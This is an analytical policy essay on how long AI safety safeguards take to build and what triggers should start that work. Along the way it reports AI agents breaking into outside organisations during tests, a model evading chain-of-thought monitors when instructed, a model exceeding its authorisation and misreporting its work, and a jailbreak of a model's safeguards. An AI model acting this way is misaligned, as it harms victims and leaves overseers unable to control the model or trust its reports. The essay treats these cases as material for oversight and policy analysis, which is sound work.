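Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days establishing the extent of the espionage campaign, banning accounts and notifying targets as it went. OpenAI, by contrast, later aimed to finish investigating the Medicare access before giving Australia a detailed account. Anthropic has not published when the campaign began, so how long it took to detect is unknown.

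The spies were customers, and Anthropic already had staff and software looking for abuse by customers. It had less time to prepare for trouble from its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the incidents back to April. If the first break-in happened that month, the public learned of it at least three months later. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that Anthropic reviewed its old tests because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic lacked routine review of its test logs.

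OpenAI had the same gap. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents and covered research work much less. When OpenAI later ran the review system from its customer products on records of the Hugging Face attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both companies monitored their products more closely than their laboratories, even though a new model spends its first weeks or months there.

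### What the companies built afterwards

By 26 August, 37 days after it began containment, OpenAI had connected its monitors to a system designed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused some training while it strengthened its controls.

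OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on the incident that had shaped it, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI built the system quickly by extending monitors it already had, so that build time is a poor guide for other companies.

Other parts were unfinished. The monitors did not yet cover every model with access to tools. OpenAI was still developing software to halt tests across the company and to stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page. It was also still writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who may decide to pause a model or notify a victim. Those rules required no new technology but took longer than the first version of the software, probably because several teams had to agree on them.

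Hugging Face improved its paging within about three days of the attack. Anthropic announced a temporary transfer of product engineers to security 32 days after disclosing its test incidents. Transferred engineers know the company's systems and can fix them, but few will have investigated an intrusion.

Thirty minutes may still be too long, since on the busiest day of the July attack the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of about 160 every half hour. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. That is a forecast by the head of a company that was calling for a slowdown, but the trend toward faster attacks is hard to dispute. As it continues, companies will have to let software stop a run and have a person review the decision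 afterwards.

### Sharing what each organisation knows

Threat-intelligence teams collect information from their own logs, public forums, black markets and other companies. In 2025 Anthropic was working with outside vendors who monitored forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. It also publishes threat-intelligence reports, which let others look for the same signs of misuse. But public reports are slow. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign came out about two months after detection, so a company that needs to act sooner must be told privately.

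One developer's logs are often not enough to reveal a whole attack. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used AI platforms from two companies to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Each company could have seen only the part that ran on its own model. Gambit Security, an outside firm, revealed the operation after recovering the attacker's materials.

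Agreements to share such information take time because competitors must trust one another with details of their weaknesses, and lawyers must settle what each may disclose about its customers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Twenty months later, in March 2025, it announced an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities among its members, then six large American companies. Hugging Face and government agencies such as Services Australia needed a warning in 2026, but they were outside the agreement.

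Governments can replace some of this trust with legal duties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australian law lets AI companies decide whether to disclose a break-in by their agents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. In November the government accepted a review's call for mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government had not yet set the deadline and planned to introduce AI legislation in 2027, so the duty will probably begin at least half a year after the incident that prompted it. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible because a company that fears punishment has a reason to keep investigating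 before it tells anyone.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised an Australian task force. Amodei's proposal is more ambitious. He wants outside evaluators with access similar to employees' to work inside each frontier company and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. This could speed up notification more than any reporting deadline, because a deadline starts to run only when the company acknowledges internally that an incident has happened. Anthropic has committed to the idea, but the evaluators would still need time to learn its systems.

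### Practice, and the time a mature team takes

Exercises are the cheapest way to find these gaps before an incident exposes them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than fifty specialists from government and industry, and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. A useful exercise can be much smaller. Services Australia could have sent a test warning to its own inbox late on a Wednesday night and timed how long it took to reach the signals directorate. The real warning took five days. OpenAI could have asked its on-call staff at three in the morning whether they would stop a test in which agents were sending each other unexpected messages.

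Experience from ordinary cybersecurity suggests that teams improve over years. The median time intruders spend in a network before anyone notices fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, according to annual reports from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Part of that drop came from criminals who announce themselves by demanding a ransom, so defenders improved less than the figures imply. Anthropic already had a security team of a few dozen people by early 2024, and more than two years later it still had to disclose break-ins that happened during its own tests.

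Hiring experienced people only partly shortens the lead time, because before 2026 almost nobody had investigated an attack by a group of AI agents. A well-funded developer starting from nothing could probably have logs, basic alerts, paid outside help and round-the-clock cover within two to four months. Building a team that recognises unfamiliar behaviour, stops it without waiting for permission and knows whom to call is more likely to take two years. No company has published a record that would confirm or refute the two-year estimate.

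## How much warning each kind of trigger gives

A safeguard that takes two years to build may be ready early or late, depending on what starts the work. Companies and lawmakers choose mainly among four triggers: a plan to use a certain amount of computing power, a developer's forecast, a test designed to catch models before they reach the capability threshold, and confirmation that a model has the dangerous capability.

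### The calculation

Let B be the build time left when the trigger fires and W the warning time. The unprotected period is

max(0, B − W).

B counts only the remaining work, so a company halfway through a two-year build has a B of twelve months. If a capability measure doubles every d months and the trigger sits k doublings below the threshold, then

W = k × d − t,

where t is the time between a model reaching the trigger level and the developer deciding to act. It includes waiting for the next round of tests, running them, and arguing about the results.

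Ignoring t, a trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings early, gives 16 months of warning if the doubling time is eight months and eight months of warning if it is four. Both speeds are realistic, since AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time for cyber skills from eight months to 4.7 within one winter.

| Build time left | Unprotected if the measure doubles every 8 months | Unprotected if it doubles every 4 months |
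|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 36 months | 20 months | 28 months |

If testing and deciding take three months, the warning falls to 13 months in the slower case and five in the faster one. The two-year build then finishes 11 or 19 months late, and in the faster case even the six-month build finishes a month late.

A wider buffer gives more warning but increases the effect of any mistake about speed. A company that sets its trigger two doublings early and expects eight months per doubling loses eight months of warning if the true figure is four. If it had set the trigger four doublings early, it would lose sixteen months but still have more warning than with the later trigger.

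To close the gap completely, the trigger has to be (B + t) / d doublings below the threshold, where B is the build time, t the testing time and d the doubling time. For a three-year build, three months of testing and a four-month doubling time, that is nearly ten doublings, or about one 860th of the dangerous level. A model that weak would be no use to an attacker. Every company at the frontier passed that point long ago, so for the slowest safeguards, a capability trigger early enough to work would mean starting now.

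Some evidence favors planning for the faster column. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and found capability on well-specified tasks improving about twice as fast as before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would shorten an eight-month doubling time to about six months at the low end and less than three at the high end. METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Skill on well-specified tasks is also only a stand-in for skill at causing harm.

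### Planned computing power

A developer has to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run, so it knows how much computing power a model will use before it knows anything about what the model can do. The EU AI Act relies on this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

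This trigger can come early because its wording covers what a company learns in advance. A company that commits its chips four months before a three-month training run could give notice seven months before the model is finished. That is enough time to adapt an existing classifier, but not to build a secure site.

But the figure is a poor guide to danger. By outside estimates, GPT-4 passed 10^25 in 2023, so the leading companies have been over the threshold for years, and a regulator learns very little when one of their new models passes it. The figure can also miss danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, assumes that ever larger pre-training runs drive progress, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Better tools and further training can improve a model as much as a pre-training run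 several times larger, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. A model that gained a dangerous skill this way would not trigger a new notification.

Lawmakers mostly use computing power for the easier job of deciding whom a law covers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic proposed a similar framework in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If such a rule covers a harmless developer, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, which is far less expensive than unnecessarily building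 an SL5 data centre.

### A developer's forecast

A forecast can in principle give any amount of warning. Anthropic's leaders looked about two years ahead when they judged that their models might soon need protection from states. Companies' published forecasts have given much less warning. In February 2025, in a phrase quoted by METR, OpenAI described its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. About five months later, in July, it treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Its November 2025 forecast for cyber gave less than three months' warning.

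Both forecasts were correct, but neither would have been early enough for a company that had not yet started work on its safeguards. Anthropic needed at least seven months for its misuse protections, even with a research programme already running. Such forecasts are most useful to a company whose safeguard is nearly finished.

Longer-range forecasts give more warning but are wrong more often. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest simulated network, but two did. AISI had better data than almost anyone and nothing to sell, so a company with a product to launch is unlikely to forecast more accurately.

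The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier that their existing models have reached, and they may give a range or a probability.

The Code doesn't specify how long before that date the work must start. A company could expect to reach the next tier in twelve months, need twenty-four to build the safeguard, and still have met its duty to forecast. It also has a reason to forecast a later date, because it pays for the early work. The forecast ranges are wide enough that it could do so without saying anything false.

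### Early-warning tests with a buffer

Testing for weaker versions of the dangerous skill avoids some of this guesswork. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests that would trigger while a model still needed six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to reach the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, that buffer would last about nine months. But if a single training run used ten times the effective compute of the last, the new model would go past the whole buffer in one step.

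A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were still rising smoothly with scale, but said it might need real predictions later. That judgement was fair in October 2024, but it would be harder to defend after 2026, when complete takeovers of simulated networks went from none to several in ten between one model and the next.

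The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, omissions that delay the warning. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months so that its staff would not rush.

Better tests are worth waiting for, but the longer interval between tests reduces the warning time. If a trigger is set two doublings before the dangerous level and the doubling time is four months, it gives eight months of warning. A model that crosses the trigger the day after a round of tests could go unnoticed for six months, leaving two months of warning. The old three-month interval would leave five. A company can recover part of the loss by running quick automatic tests on every checkpoint and saving the slow ones for models that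 come close to the trigger.

Google DeepMind instead sizes its buffer by the time between rounds of tests. Its framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Since its first version, in May 2024, the framework has used early-warning tests meant to raise an alert if a model might reach a critical level before the next round. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack and that a model at the critical level might follow within months. It responded by speeding up work on its safeguards.

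This design makes it likely that Google will know about a dangerous model in time. Whether it will also have a safeguard in time depends on B, which isn't used to set the size of the buffer. A few months is enough to retrain classifiers and verify customers, but a company that started work on physical security only when the alert came would be years late.

### Dates instead of tests

In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from using tests to trigger work on safeguards. Version 3 of its policy introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set safety goals with target dates, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. By the end of May Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.3.

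A date-based trigger starts the work regardless of what the latest model can do. This suits safeguards that take so long to build that a test-based trigger would have to be set unreasonably low. The company also doesn't have to argue over whether a score is high enough. But the date doesn't move when capabilities arrive early, and a voluntary roadmap has no automatic penalty for missing a goal.

On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the first roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are much easier to do on time than securing model weights against a state, so they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic will meet the harder goals on time.

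### Why confirmation is slow

A trigger that requires confirmation of a dangerous capability gives the fewest false alarms but the least warning. The warning time is negative, because the capability already exists while the developer is confirming it.

In cyber, the delay between suspecting a dangerous capability and confirming it can be short because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after finding that it could not rule this out. The delay is much longer in biology. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

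A model near a threshold passes the easy written tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger, though they don't prove it. The developer then needs a trial with human participants, which means recruiting them, getting safety approval, supervising the laboratory and analysing the results. By the time the developer finishes, it is selling a stronger model than the one it tested.

When Anthropic explained the rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it said it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but that even the long laboratory trial it had supported did not show that the risk was high.

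If a developer can prove neither safety nor danger for z months, a trigger that fires on proof of danger comes at least z months later than one that fires when the developer can no longer prove safety. For biology at Anthropic, z was more than nine months, with no visible end. The choice between these triggers affects the length of the unprotected period more than any other choice about the burden of proof.

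A similar zone has opened for AI systems that could automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already found a way round this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Staff can judge whether a model beats Opus 4.5 far more easily than whether it has reached an abstract capability level. But Anthropic only had to write a report, and a company would be slower to accept such an easily met trigger for something expensive.

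### Activating ASL-3 without confirmation

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a company acting before it had proof. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need these protections, and it worked to finish them. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. It applied the protections as a precautionary and provisional measure, and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without them.

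In February 2025 the remaining build time was a little under three months and the warning turned out to be 87 days, so the formula gives an unprotected period of about zero. If Anthropic had waited for proof before finishing the work, it would have waited more than nine months and then needed up to three more to finish, leaving a gap of close to a year with better models on sale throughout.

Two things made it fairly easy to act early. Anthropic had been working on the protections since 2023, so only the last stretch of work had to start after the February warning. The misuse protections were also easy to reverse, because a company can loosen a classifier in a day if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. Neither is true of a secure data centre, so the case is good evidence for acting early on classifiers but weaker evidence for acting early on buildings.

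Anthropic's decision also depended on its own judgement, and another developer with the same test results could have called the evidence ambiguous and kept selling. OpenAI has made the same choice as Anthropic, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and restricting work on Astra when it could not rule out the next level. But OpenAI's written rule sets a later trigger than its practice does, because the text in METR's comparison applies to models that "reach" a threshold.

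Reaching OpenAI's High level can also serve as a warning that Critical may follow. OpenAI defines High as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm, and Critical as a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. In cyber, the two came about six months apart. Safeguards for Critical have to work during development, so on that timeline a company would have less than six months after reaching High to prepare them, and it would be wise to start immediately.

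| Trigger | Warning | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planned computing power | Several months, from reserving the chips to a finished model | Fires for almost every frontier model, and misses gains from later training and better tools |
| Developer's forecast | Three to five months in OpenAI's published cases, longer if the company looks further ahead | Grows less reliable with distance, and the forecaster pays for an early date |
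| Early-warning test with a buffer | k × d − t, so anything from 2 to 16 months in the examples above | A large new model can jump the buffer, and weak tests fire late |
| Capability that the developer can't rule out | About zero | Some false alarms |
| Confirmed capability | Below zero, by weeks in cyber and more than nine months in biology | Few false alarms |

A company should therefore not tie all its safeguards to one trigger. Work on buildings and chips needs to be triggered by a date or a long-range forecast. An early-warning test gives enough time to adapt classifiers and train staff. Evidence that a developer can no longer rule out a capability comes late for building anything new, but it is a sensible signal to switch on safeguards that already exist.

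### What the laws require

California's law lets companies choose their own triggers. A large developer must publish a framework that sets out the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a buffer, but a company that writes one into its framework must keep to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Such a report comes too late to warn the company that had the incident, but it may warn others.

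Companies have a reason to keep their published text modest, because the legal duty attaches to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company will, if it has to, write one document to satisfy the law and use another "for real". Anthropic may have only wanted to keep revising its own policy freely, but the stricter trigger still need not be the enforceable one.

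Two proposals for federal law would set late triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework from OpenAI under which CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, would test each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the testing requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Tests also take longest for models close to a threshold, so CAISI would be most likely to miss the deadline for the models that most need testing.

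The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill under which the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. By the time the department could prove a risk that specific, the capability would exist and people might already be using it.

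### Amodei's proposal to block training

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a much stronger law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, far earlier than the usual check before release. The government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

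The fifth principle bears most directly on lead times. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set the thresholds, and that Amodei prefers them to limits on computing power but gives no values for them.

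Such a rule would enforce a block that makes the company wait B − W months for a late safeguard, whereas a voluntary policy leaves the public in danger for that time. But the regulator has to know before training that the finished model will cross the threshold, which brings back all the difficulties of forecasting. If it finds out afterwards, the weights already exist and someone can steal them.

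The waits could also be very long. In the faster case above, a two-year build would mean a wait of sixteen months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator enforcing a sixteen-month wait would face heavy pressure to accept a weaker safeguard.

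Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much sharper slowdown, doubt the whole approach. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares schemes in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before it may proceed to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so approvals would rest on judgements with no principled basis and companies would carry on as before with official approval.

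Lawmakers could meet the objection about braking late by setting lower thresholds, with a buffer calculated from the build time. The objection about judgement is harder to meet, especially for the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. For misuse and theft, evaluators have something to measure, such as the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the attack routes that RAND lists. These measures are rough, but an agency could write a usable rule around them.

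Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that disputed decisions are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He also supports the proposals on assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. He disagrees about the main tool, preferring a cap on the computing power that companies spend on improving their models.

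Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an auditor would verify the figures, and only a fixed share could go to research on new capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. A cap doesn't require judging any particular model, and it lengthens d for every capability at once. If it lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, the gap for a two-year build would fall from sixteen months to eight. It would also slow useful research, and the one-year estimate comes from rough modelling by the cap's advocates.

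The same group's modelling suggests that Amodei's speed limit would gain less time. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic is trying on itself would delay it by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week training delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. These estimates are very uncertain, but two extra months would make little difference to a safeguard that is sixteen months late.

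Others object that the plan does too little or can't be trusted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI calls the essay very good but predicts that Anthropic will go on opposing strong laws, because the only federal bill it has supported was the October draft. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, so Bullock's prediction can be tested once someone writes them into a bill.

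Small companies and foreign rivals raise different problems. Tech Trenches argues that a firm fresh from an $81 billion share offering can easily afford government tests and waiting periods, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would have to cover the same costs with a fraction of the money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow American developers. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If that is right, the United States could make its companies wait for a classifier and probably still keep some of its lead. A two-year wait for a secure site would be much harder to justify without an agreement with China.

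## Delaying release until safeguards are ready

One objection to the argument for early obligations is that a developer can keep a model in-house if its safeguard is late. The argument assumes that nothing developers will do before the safeguard is ready lowers the risk enough. If they will reliably hold models back until then, that assumption is false.

Companies held models back several times in 2026, so delaying release has precedent. How well it works depends on which safeguard is missing and how early the company stops.

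### Which safeguards a delay can replace

A developer can stop before it trains a model, before its staff use the model for everyday work, or before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides development into similar stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

Delaying release works well when the missing safeguard is a misuse classifier. The classifier is meant to keep outsiders from getting harmful help, and they can't get any from a model they can't use. While it lasts, a delay is also more reliable than a classifier, since AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Employees could still misuse the model, but there are far fewer of them and the company knows who they are.

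Delaying release does much less to protect a model's weights from theft, because they are on the company's servers from the first saved copy. A delay does reduce the number of copies, since a company that sells a model widely usually runs it in other firms' data centres as well as its own. But a thief needs only one copy, and until the model is released, theft is the only way for an outsider to get it.

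Internal controls are the monitoring and isolation that stop a model from doing damage while the company trains, tests and uses it. All of that activity continues when the company delays release. In its September account of the Astra model, OpenAI listed two ways a model could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious users could direct it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI noted that the second applies to internal development as well as to release. In the Hugging Face attack, a model took such actions during a test.

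| Missing safeguard | Delay the release | Also limit internal use | Delay the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Internal monitoring and isolation | Not covered | Partly, since training and tests still run | Covered |
| Security for the weights | Barely | Barely | Covered |
| Incident response | Only for misuse by customers | Partly | Covered |

The last column applies only to the new model. A company that postpones its next training run still has to protect the weights it already holds.

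If the company postpones reinforcement learning, the model gains no new skills, but a well-funded thief could still steal the pre-trained weights and continue the training. Only delaying pre-training keeps the new weights from existing. That delay has to last until the safeguard is ready, which might take three months for a classifier that is nearly finished and thirty months for the buildings and chips of an SL5 site.

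### The delays of 2026

| When | What the company held back | For how long | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Claude Mythos Preview, from general release | About two months, until Fable 5 | Cyber classifiers, and repairs by selected organisations |
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a government order | 19 days | A classifier against the reported bypass |
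| After the July attack | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolation, network limits, wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause | Smaller runs to test the safeguards |
| 7 August to 3 September | Astra's release, and internal work on it that fell short of new controls | 27 days from announcement to rollout | Encrypted checkpoints, monitoring, training to refuse |
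| From late September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | No end date announced | Additional safeguards |
| From 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Stricter evidence of aligned behaviour |
| November to January 2027 | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Security for the weights, alignment |
| From November | General release of some new Anthropic models | Until classifiers improve | Misuse classifiers |

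The clearest case of a restricted release, in which only vetted users get the model, is Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April the company gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, according to the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. This let the company test its filters on real customers without giving them the stronger model.

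In April, Anthropic said that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company launched Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model, less than three months later, on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had taken at least seven months to build its classifiers for biological weapons, so a company can evidently build its second set faster.

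The speed came partly from extra staff and partly from stricter filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much wider margin than in any earlier launch. A developer in a hurry can often accept more false alarms instead of spending months building a more precise classifier, but more legitimate users then have their requests blocked.

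OpenAI used its August delay of Astra to protect against more than misuse by customers. On 7 August it announced that it was pausing the internal work that did not meet its new controls. It was also adding isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use in which the model could take actions. It began the rollout on 3 September, two days after it had rated the model Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by then the company also required an alignment evaluation before any internal use. The safeguards it worked on during the delay fall in three of the four rows of the first table.

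On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover situations it already knew about.

The safety overview also describes a weakness that remained after the delay. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the visible reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told it to evade those monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Extra weeks help engineers finish work they know how to do, such as encrypting files, but help much less if the next model is harder to monitor than the last, because the safeguard then gets weaker as the developer improves the model.

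On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. It was more persistent than earlier models, and that persistence was hard to separate from its tendency to exceed its authorisation. Keeping the model from customers removed only part of the danger, because the problem was the model's own behaviour.

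A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). By November it was training frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models were trying to break out of the new enclosures. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after shelving 6.1.

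Google also restricted a model, though for less time. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited access at first. Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic's calls for a slowdown.

Amodei's second essay on pacing describes Anthropic's November delays. The company had postponed pre-training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable ones. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies to pre-training, not to the model's release, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. *Anthropic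 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says pre-training was moved from November to January and that no particular incident caused the delay. The pause on releases has no end date and depends on the classifiers.

Of the delays in the table, only the pre-training delay prevented new weights from existing, so only that one could substitute for weight security. Six weeks is enough time to finish work already under way, such as moving research into restricted clusters, but it is a small fraction of the time the strongest security takes and far too short to build a secure site.

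### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The June suspension differs from the other delays because a government ordered it and the model was already on sale. On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed this and identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

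Anthropic disputed that the danger was serious. It found that older and weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. These tests suggest that the bypass gave attackers no new abilities, although both findings come from Anthropic, which the order had hurt. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

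The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

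The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own systems, so this kind of release is partly reversible. Withdrawing the model does not stop people from using stolen copies or published weights.

### What a delay buys when others catch up

A hold protects the public from misuse only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. If the company holds the model for D months and an equally capable model becomes freely available after L months, the protection lasts

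min(D, L) months.

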